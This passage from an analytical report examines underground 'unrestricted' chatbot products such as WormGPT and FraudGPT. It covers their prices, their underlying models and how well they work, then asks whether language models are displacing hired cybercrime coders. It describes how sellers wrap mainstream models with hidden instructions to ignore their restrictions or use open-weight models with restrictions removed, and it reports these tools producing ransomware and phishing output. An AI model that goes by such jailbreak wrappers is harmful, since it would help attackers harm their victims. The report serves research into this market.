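The researchers identified the model behind seven products. Six ran on models from OpenAI, and the seventh ran on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with its restrictions removed. Most of the sellers had built a wrapper around someone else's model, so their business depended on a company that had no reason to keep it going. In January 2024, OpenAI retired some of its older models, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March, only four of the nine products the researchers had tested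 were still available.

### How well they worked

Lin and colleagues sent each product 31 malicious requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, three times each. Code passed if it compiled and VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs, did not flag it. A phishing email passed if it was easy to read and got through a spam filter.

| Product | Price in 2023 | Model behind it | Code answers that passed | Emails that passed |
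|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | OpenAI | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI | 63% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI | 52% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not identified | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Altered Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI | 19% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not identified | 11% | 0% |
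| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Free chatbots on FlowGPT (average) | Free | Various | 29% | 4% |
| Free chatbots on Poe (average) | Free | Various | 25% | 5% |

The researchers found no clear link between price and quality. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, did much better than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month. On code, the average free chatbot also beat five of the nine commercial products. But the researchers tested every commercial product they could get and included only free chatbots that gave at least one usable answer, which biases the comparison in favor of the free ones.

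Code that passes these tests can still be useless. The researchers asked for programs that would exploit two known flaws in software for call centres, and received 50. Twenty-two compiled, but none worked. Eight only printed a description of the flaw, and eight downloaded the web page that described it.

The emails weren't especially convincing either. In a survey of 83 Americans, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older phishing emails written without a language model. However, the participants knew they were looking for phishing and also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails.

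All these data are from 2023, and most of the products ran on GPT-3.5 or an older model. The same kind of wrapper built today would use a far better model, so the table is a poor guide to what a customer would now get. The findings about fraud, misleading prices and reliance on other companies' models are less outdated.

### Other people's WormGPTs

Nobody can enforce a trademark in the underground, so a brand name is a weaker sign of who made a product than it is in lawful trade. Other sellers soon began to use WormGPT's name, and CyberScoop reports that "WormGPTs" has become a general word for chatbots of this kind.

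The security company Cato Networks examined two versions that had appeared on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both sellers used models that other companies had trained. The first version ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The second passed requests to Grok, a mainstream model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with hidden instructions to ignore its restrictions.

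WormGPT 4 went on sale around September 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists its prices as $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. The lifetime price is less than five monthly payments, much like the pricing of lifetime malware licences in 2024.

WormGPT 4 produced a working script and a ransom note when Unit 42 asked it for a program to lock the PDF files on a Windows computer. Although ransomware code was already easy to get, Unit 42 regards the result as evidence that beginners can now launch attacks that used to need knowledgeable hackers.

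SOCRadar's researchers were less impressed when they bought access to a WormGPT-branded chatbot in 2026, possibly from a different seller. It produced a convincing fake login page and a keylogger much like ones they could find online, but its ransomware hardly worked. They call the experience "mediocre at best", though they think the product could be dangerous.

Paid products also compete with free ones. KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 first noticed in July 2025, is free to download and took the researchers less than five minutes to set up. Its creator claimed more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week.

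### The market in 2026

According to Rapid7, the newer products called WormGPT share no code with the original. Sellers also treat many other names as disposable, dropping a brand when it is shut down or customers stop trusting it, and starting again under a new one. This weakens seller reputation, one of the main protections that forums give buyers, because sellers can escape a bad reputation by changing names.

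FraudGPT has lasted longer than most such models. It appeared in mid-2023, when Lin and colleagues recorded a price of €90 a month, and Rapid7 says it has since become little more than a wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. Rapid7 believes most buyers use it for routine fraud, such as fake login pages and scam scripts, and not for complex malware. A fraudster could do much of this with a mainstream model, although it would refuse some requests.

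GhostGPT, a chatbot on Telegram, is advertised as easy to use and unrestricted. Xanthorox's seller claims to offer a platform with several models that can help with many parts of an attack. Rapid7 warns that there is limited evidence for what either product can do. Some systems cost thousands of dollars, and their buyers pay for a reliable operator and for connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits and stealers.

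Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) reports that the seller of MessiahGPT claims to have trained a new model from scratch with no concept of harm. The service offers 50 free questions without registration, then charges from $8 a month. Training a competitive model from scratch costs far more than such a business is likely to earn, so the claim is hard to believe. Trellix says it can't check the claim.

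The other product, APEX AI, costs $100 a month. In an advertisement on the Exploit forum, the seller describes it as ordinary AI with no magic in it and tells people who expect finished malware from a single request to look elsewhere. Another seller, possibly related, offers a version that customers run on their own servers. Trellix saw interest from buyers within a day but could not confirm that the product works as advertised.

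The most detailed look inside one of these products comes from a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (roughly "Hackers got conned too"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the researchers found sellers charging $60 to $700 for ordinary language models passed off as specialised hacking AI, and that they obtained the leaked source code of one such service.

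The service ran on an open-weight model from Mistral that based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The model had hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions. The seller also advertised that the service could automatically scan computers for vulnerabilities and produce malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection, but it could do neither. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid.

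### Building one at home

Customers could often have built something similar themselves. After leading the Malla study, Lin searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, for open-weight models without effective restrictions. Testing hundreds of thousands of models one by one was impractical, so Lin's team mapped how they were related, since a model inherits much of its behaviour from the model and data its developer started with. From about 1,200 known examples, the team identified 11,598 unrestricted models and found no mistakes in a random check of 84.

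They then searched three underground forums for the names of these models. The search returned 16,106 listings, of which only 32 were relevant, and those 32 mentioned 61 different models. Some model names are also ordinary words, such as Dolphin and Capybara, which probably accounts for many of the irrelevant results, so the low share doesn't mean that offenders had little interest. The search would also have missed any seller who didn't name the model they were using.

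Of the 32 listings, 20 promoted a product. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build an alternative to products like WormGPT on one's own computer, and recommended 60 of the 61 models. One of these listings included a script for a home-made chatbot called DarkGPT, which is also the name of a product in the Malla study. Someone who reads these forums before buying a chatbot therefore has a reasonable chance of learning how to avoid paying for one.

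Lin's team also found 52 websites that offered unrestricted models to the public. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Much of the demand for unrestricted models is unrelated to cybercrime.

### Why people still buy

CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* ("Ordinary neural networks are sold to beginner attackers as hacking software", 2026) puts an ordinary AI subscription at $20 to $50 a month. It seems odd that anyone would pay $60 to $700 for an inferior product sold under a criminal brand.

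The simplest explanation is that buyers can't tell good products from bad ones before they pay, as in any market for lemons. Free trials should help, such as the 50 free questions MessiahGPT offers. One forum member who tried the XXXGPT demonstration noticed that it still refused requests, and another asked whether the seller was offering anything more than a jailbreak.

But a short trial mainly shows whether the chatbot refuses. A beginner who asks for malware and gets two pages of code can't easily tell whether it would work. People who could tell are also the most able to get the same code from a mainstream or open-weight model. This leaves the market with customers who are easy to disappoint. Check Point Research (2026) similarly links the forum debates about which kind of model to use to less skilled offenders, and finds that more advanced attackers combine several kinds.

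A seller can stay in business with very few of these customers, because he has no model to train and few costs until somebody uses the service. Only about one in 20 registered users of the leaked service paid, but that was still 200 people. News coverage brings in more customers, which may be why sellers keep reusing a name as well known as WormGPT. Few disappointed customers can get their money back, especially if they paid in cryptocurrency through a website or a Telegram bot, where no forum holds the payment until the product arrives.

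Some buyers, however, have a good reason to pay, because it saves them from looking for a new jailbreak every week or so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search takes two hours a week. If 50 people each do their own, they spend about 400 hours a month in total, while a seller who does it once for everyone spends eight. If each customer pays $40 a month more than an ordinary subscription costs, he pays $5 for each hour saved, and the seller earns $250 for each hour worked.

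Buyers also pay for privacy, or at least the appearance of it. An ordinary subscription usually leaves a record of the customer's bank card, but MessiahGPT accepts only cryptocurrency and doesn't check who its customers are. A wrapper hides its customers from the company whose model it uses, because the company sees only the seller's account.

Customers of these services have to trust the seller, who may be able to read everything they write. In February 2026 a member of BreachForums published what he claimed was the database of a website operating under the WormGPT name, with the email addresses, payment data and subscription records of more than 19,000 people. SOCRadar treats the leak as a claim, while AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* reports it as fact. If the leak is real, these users would have been better hidden if they had run a model on their own computers.

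### What a sale proves

A sale shows that the buyer expected the product to be worth its price. Renewals would be better evidence of whether it was, but researchers rarely see them, and a customer with a lifetime licence never has to renew.

Other figures are even weaker evidence of sales. The Telegram channel for WormGPT 4 had 571 subscribers in late 2025, but reading a channel is free, and people who register on a website may only be curious. If the same share of people paid in the alleged leak of 19,000 users as on the Russian service, fewer than 1,000 of them were customers. The two products with a reported number of paying customers had about 200 each, while Poison Claude, which resold discounted access to mainstream models, had 881. Most of the underground demand for AI seems to be for mainstream models.

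The price might also indicate how much buyers dislike mainstream models' restrictions, but only if they know what they are buying. Someone who knowingly pays $60 for a wrapper when a subscription costs $20 apparently values fewer refusals and more privacy at $40 or more a month. The customers of the service that Positive Technologies examined had read advertisements for functions that didn't exist, so their payments mostly show that the advertising worked.

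These figures don't measure what customers did with the chatbots' answers. Some WormGPT buyers no doubt wrote phishing emails with it, and others probably asked it a few forbidden questions and lost interest. Sales of these chatbots are therefore weak evidence that language models have increased crime, and little evidence of whether other sellers have lost business.

### Why a wrapper adds a service

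A wrapper is itself a cybercrime service, so a customer who switches to one still pays another offender.

If a fraudster who pays a coder $100 a month replaces him with a $20 subscription to a mainstream model, the trade in cybercrime services loses $100 a month. If he switches to a $60 wrapper instead, the coder still loses $100 but the wrapper's seller gains $60, so the trade loses only $40. A beginner who has never hired anyone and buys the same wrapper adds $60 a month to the trade. The seller may have to pay some of that to an AI company, unless he uses stolen access or runs an open-weight model.

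Researchers haven't asked customers what they would have bought otherwise, so nobody knows how many resemble the fraudster and how many the beginner. The quality of the products in the Malla study suggests that few could have replaced a competent coder in 2023. Most of the money was probably new to the trade, or came from customers who would otherwise have wasted it on another disappointing product. A wrapper around a much better model could take more work from coders, though part of the income they lost would go to the wrapper's seller.

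Sellers of wrappers depend on mainstream models and also compete with them. When mainstream models get cheaper, sellers' costs fall, but customers can also switch to those models for less. Customers stay because mainstream models refuse some requests.

Open-weight models limit how much sellers can charge for a way round closed models' refusals. Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models catch up with closed ones on hacking tasks in five to 13 months. As open-weight models get easier to install, sellers of wrappers will increasingly have to rely on customers who don't know they could run one themselves.

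## Whether hired coders are losing work

Language models can write code, so if they displace any sellers of cybercrime services, hired coders should be among the first to lose customers. Some forum members say this is already happening. Their reports are hard to interpret, but researchers have followed lawful freelance programmers, who do similar work, since ChatGPT's release, and the findings give some idea of how large the effect could be.

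### What coders on the forums report

Hughes and colleagues found increasing evidence of a serious tightening in the market for software services in posts from the first half of 2026. Many members said that prices were dropping and freelance work was becoming scarce. The researchers don't give prices or the number of these reports, and they don't separate work for offenders from legal work.

The most detailed complaint they quote, from late 2025, is about legitimate work. A web developer who looked for clients on Discord wrote that freelancing no longer paid, because anyone could vibe code a few projects and advertise as a professional with years of experience. Another member replied that good developers could still find work if they were clearly better than the average vibe coder and had a record that customers trusted.

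The developer blamed new competitors, which is a different problem from customers buying less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers post 100 jobs a month and 200 coders compete for them, so each coder gets a job every two months on average. If language models let another 200 people offer the same work, each coder gets one every four months. The original 200 will say they have less work, although customers are buying as much as before. Prices will probably fall too. Displacement means that customers want fewer coders, and a coder can't tell from his own lack of work whether that has happened.

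Sophos found posts more clearly about crime, in which members worried that AI would leave less work, particularly in malware development and scripting. But these are fears about the future, and Sophos doesn't say how many people share them. Other members disparaged AI and urged people to rely on their own skills, though coders afraid of losing customers would have reason to write the same thing. On the forums most concerned with coding, many members claim to recognise AI-written code by its style, and Hughes and colleagues report that using it remains controversial there. A coder on such a forum may be able to charge more for writing the code himself, if buyers believe that he did.

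The CrimeBB study can't show whether customers are posting fewer requests, because it covers only threads found by searching for words connected with AI. The sample leaves out customers who ask for a coder without using any of those words, as well as those who used to ask and now use Claude.

### What happened to lawful freelancers

On a freelancing platform, clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, so researchers can measure how much work clients want. The economists Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied Upwork partly because its jobs are typically short, as they explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* Clients who hire for a few weeks at a time can quickly change how they hire.

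Studies of these platforms commonly use a method called difference-in-differences, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Researchers compare the change in demand for work that a model can do with the change over the same period for work that it can't do, and attribute the difference to the model. The method assumes that demand for the two kinds of work would otherwise have risen or fallen together.

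Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared demand for "automation-prone" work (writing, engineering, and software, app and web development) with demand for "manual-intensive" work (data entry, video and audio services), using nearly 1.4 million job posts from a large platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone work had fallen by 21% relative to manual-intensive work. The fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software, apps and websites, and 10% for engineering. Demand also fell further for the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes it more likely that ChatGPT was the cause.

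The result depends a good deal on the comparison. According to averages in Demirci and colleagues' paper, job posts in a typical country and week fell by about 30% for software, 21% for data entry, and 7% each for video and audio. Software posts therefore fell by only about 11% relative to data entry alone, but by about 25% relative to video and audio alone. Data entry is a doubtful comparison, since a model can do some of it. If ChatGPT was already reducing demand for data entry, the paper's estimate of the relative fall in software posts is too low.

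Liu and colleagues got a very similar figure from 1.6 million jobs. Posts for the work most exposed to ChatGPT fell by 22.1% relative to other work, or about 20% after converting from logarithms. The value of completed contracts fell further, by about 27%, and the average number of bids per job rose by about 15%. But the two studies may well have used the same platform, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They cover almost the same two years, and one counts 2,712 skill labels while the other counts 2,719.

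Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for work that ChatGPT could replace fell by 7%, or by 25% relative to posts for work that it didn't affect. Posts for the unaffected work must therefore have grown by about a quarter, which accounts for most of the 25%. A writer on that platform would have noticed only the 7% fall. Teutloff and colleagues classed most programming as complementary to language models, whereas Demirci and colleagues classed it as automation-prone. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for some kinds of programming rose substantially.

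All three studies end in 2023, when models were much worse at programming. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) has newer figures from Upwork. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share of all job posts fell by almost two percentage points, the largest drop of any kind of work. Scripts and small utilities fell from about 1.3% of posts to 1.0%, while mobile app development rose by 2.3 points to 7.8%.

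These are shares, so they don't show whether clients posted more or fewer jobs of each kind. Chin and colleagues also compared 63 kinds of work with what people use ChatGPT for. In 43 of them, work common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork or work uncommon in ChatGPT gained share, as displacement would predict. The other 20 went the opposite way, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple pattern of substitution. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both prefer people to believe that clients still need freelancers as well as AI. Still, scripts and websites are probably closer than mobile apps to what most offenders hire a coder for.

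Companies seem to respond to coding tools by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing existing staff. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines the effect of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational firms. Firms that badly need programmers might adopt such a tool sooner, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used the dates on which firms were already due to review their software purchases. A year after a review led a firm to adopt Copilot, it was hiring 29% fewer technical staff each quarter, but departures and the total technical workforce hadn't changed. If criminal groups behave the same way, coders on monthly salaries would keep their jobs, while those looking for work on forums would find fewer openings.

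Some customers who stop hiring freelancers seem to spend the money on AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) compares what firms spent on freelance marketplaces and on AI providers between 2021 and 2025, and concludes that firms were replacing labour with AI. Researchers can't easily make this comparison for offenders, because their model subscriptions look like anyone else's.

Forum members may also blame AI for a weak job market that has other causes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that job advertisements depend on general hiring conditions as well as AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research from Denmark that found AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among early-career workers.

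### Beginners, experts and the price of a script

Studies differ on which freelancers lose most. Liu and colleagues found that people with better ratings and higher earnings per bid were the most likely to move into programming, where the average job paid $345, compared with $239 for other work. But *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reports that Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that highly rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than others and may have suffered most. Both findings can be true, because skilled people may be the best at moving into new work and also have the most to lose in their old work.

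Newer evidence is worse for beginners. Raymond and Dillon found that hiring slowed mainly in junior jobs that consist mostly of coding, while firms shifted towards experienced people who also design software. Clients posted fewer jobs for novices even in the kinds of work that Teutloff and colleagues expected ChatGPT to help.

A customer can bargain for a lower price by pointing to language models, even if he has never used one. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. One said that clients offered her less, telling her "I can do this with AI, too." Somebody who wants a simple script from a hired coder can make the same argument. It is less convincing from a customer who wants malware, because a mainstream model may refuse to write it.

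Prices can also fall for several reasons at once. A freelancer who had moved from graphic design to academic writing told Hasan that designers he knew once refused to make a logo for less than $5, and that people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced sellers first, then template websites and AI. Only three of the 30 freelancers described pressure on prices, and none was a software developer.

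One web developer said that clients often built 60 to 70% of a program with AI, got stuck, and then needed a fairly senior developer to finish it. The CrimeBB researchers report that some newcomers have code they can't maintain, which suggests that offenders may want the same help. A beginner who used to write simple scripts for them probably couldn't provide it. Rajpal argues in a position paper that clients pay less for correcting a model's work than they once paid for original work, even when correcting it is harder. But on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and offered higher pay. Experienced coders on criminal forums may be in a better position than the freelancers Rajpal describes, because buyers there can't easily judge quality and already pay more for a seller they trust.

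### The same test on a forum

A researcher could apply difference-in-differences to an archive of forum posts such as CrimeBB, which academics can use under a licence. They would first separate posts by people who want to hire a coder from posts by coders who want work, because only the hiring posts measure demand. They would then compare the change in hiring posts after a chosen date with the change in requests for a service that a model can't supply, such as cash-out.

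Suppose, with invented numbers, that coding requests fall from 100 a month to 70, while cash-out requests fall by 10%, from 50 to 45, perhaps because the forum is less popular than it was. If coding requests had also fallen by 10%, there would be 90. The test attributes only the difference between 90 and 70, a 22% fall, to models.

With so few posts, the gap could easily be due to chance. If these are the totals for one month before and one month after the date, and requests arrive independently, a 95% range for the effect runs from a 53% fall to a 29% rise. With ten times as many requests, the range would be a fall of between 9% and 34%, which would be fairly good evidence that something had affected coding requests.

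The researcher has to choose the cutoff date before looking at the results, because a forum's numbers fluctuate and some date will always seem to fit. Early 2026, when large numbers of forum members started using Claude for coding, is more relevant than the obvious choice, ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because models could do much less of a coder's work in 2022. But the 2026 date leaves less than a year of later data, and some customers had started using models well before it.

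Requests may also have been falling before ChatGPT's release. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives the example of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Activity there was already declining, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. Researchers who compared it with similar websites still found a further drop after the release. Forum members similarly describe a long decline since the early to mid 2010s. Demirci and colleagues excluded several kinds of work from their main analysis, including search-engine optimisation, because demand for them had not moved in parallel with the rest before the release. A forum study would need to make the same check for coding and cash-out.

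### When models change the comparison too

The test assumes that models have no effect on requests for cash-out. But if models make fraud cheaper or bring in newcomers, more people will need to cash out. Because the test compares coding with cash-out, it will then overstate how much work coders have lost.

The table shows how much this matters. In every row the researcher sees 70 requests for coding and 45 for cash-out. The rows differ only in the number of cash-out requests there would have been without models, which nobody can observe.

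| Cash-out requests without models | Coding requests without models | Effect of models on coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | Fall of 30% |
| 45 | 90 | Fall of 22% |
| 40 | 80 | Fall of 12.5% |
| 35 | 70 | None |

In the last row, models have led to ten extra requests for cash-out and taken no work from coders. In the top row, models have reduced demand for cash-out, perhaps because offenders use AI-generated documents to open accounts and need fewer money mules. The test would then understate how much work coders have lost.

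Comparing demand for coding with demand for cash-out can't show whether a model is a substitute for coders or a complement to them. Demand for coding responds to the model's price by s(σ − η), where σ measures how easily the model can replace the coder and η measures how much crime responds to its own cost. Demand for cash-out follows the same formula with a much lower σ. Subtracting one response from the other cancels η and leaves s multiplied by the difference between the two values of σ. But whether the model is a substitute or a complement depends on whether σ is larger than η.

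In the earlier invented example, where σ was 0.3 and η was 1.5, a 10% fall in the model's price raised demand for the service by 2.4%. If that service is coding, and a model can't replace any cash-out work, demand for cash-out rises by 3%. Coding requests therefore fall by 0.6% relative to cash-out requests, and the researcher reports a small displacement of coders even though they gained customers.

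A better comparison would be a type of request that rises and falls with the forum's popularity but not with the amount of crime. Requests for online game accounts are one example, because these accounts were a common subject on Hack Forums and demand for them probably depends very little on the cost of fraud. If coding requests fell relative to both game accounts and cash-out, the case that language models are displacing hired coders would be much stronger than if they fell relative to only one.

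Studies of lawful freelance work have a similar weakness. A client who saves money by writing with ChatGPT may spend it on a video, which raises demand in the comparison group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people in a market affect one another and that this problem has no complete solution. They rely mainly on the number of jobs clients post, which they think is less affected than the number of freelancers who bid.

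### Requests that disappear for other reasons

Police closing a forum could produce the invented result even if nobody had replaced a coder with a model. Suppose that one forum has 60 coding requests and 10 cash-out requests a month, and another has 40 of each. Police close the first forum. Half of its users post their requests on the second forum instead, and the rest move somewhere researchers can't see. The second forum now has 70 coding requests and 45 cash-out requests. A researcher who adds up all the posts will find the same 22% fall in coding requests relative to cash-out requests as in the example. Counting only forums that stay open doesn't solve this, because the second forum's coding requests have risen from 40 to 70. The researcher would have to leave out the months around the closure, or find a forum that few of the displaced users joined.

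People can also leave forums without police action. If coders and their customers switch to Telegram sooner than people looking for cash-out services, coding requests on forums will fall even if coders have the same amount of work.

Private deals also make it harder to judge demand for coders from forum posts. A customer who finds a reliable coder can keep hiring him without posting again, so one request may represent an hour's work or several years' salary. Cash-out is hard to study because hardly anyone on Hack Forums advertised money laundering or looked for mules in public, so there may be too few posts to compare.

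Scams and automated posts add fake requests to the count. For example, a request from someone posing as a customer to get a free sample is counted as demand for coding. Hughes and colleagues also found that forum members use language models to write low-quality posts that build their reputations, and that some forum owners have added chatbot content. These posts would be difficult to remove, and they have become more common over the same years in which a researcher would look for a fall in demand.

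Models may also reduce traffic to the forums. Members attribute some of the decline to the AI summaries in Google's search results. If people who want code are more likely than others to ask a chatbot first, they will visit less often and see fewer offers from coders. Some of them would have hired a coder only because they happened to be on the forum. Coders would lose these requests because of models, even though the customers may have bought nothing instead.

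Nobody seems to have published such a test. The only before-and-after study that Hughes and colleagues mention in their review of earlier research is Luu and Samuel's, which counted reports of abuse and scams and had no comparison group. Studies by Van Wegberg and colleagues and by Akyazi and colleagues showed that researchers can sort very large numbers of criminal advertisements by type of service, but their data end before ChatGPT's release.

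A study that used similar methods on recent posts should also record the prices customers offer, since coders who use models may charge less without losing any customers. Counting scripts and websites separately from malware that needs constant renewal would help, because evidence from lawful work suggests that customers will stop paying for short, simple jobs first. Coders who keep updating a crypter to evade antivirus software could still be busy after script writers have run out of customers.
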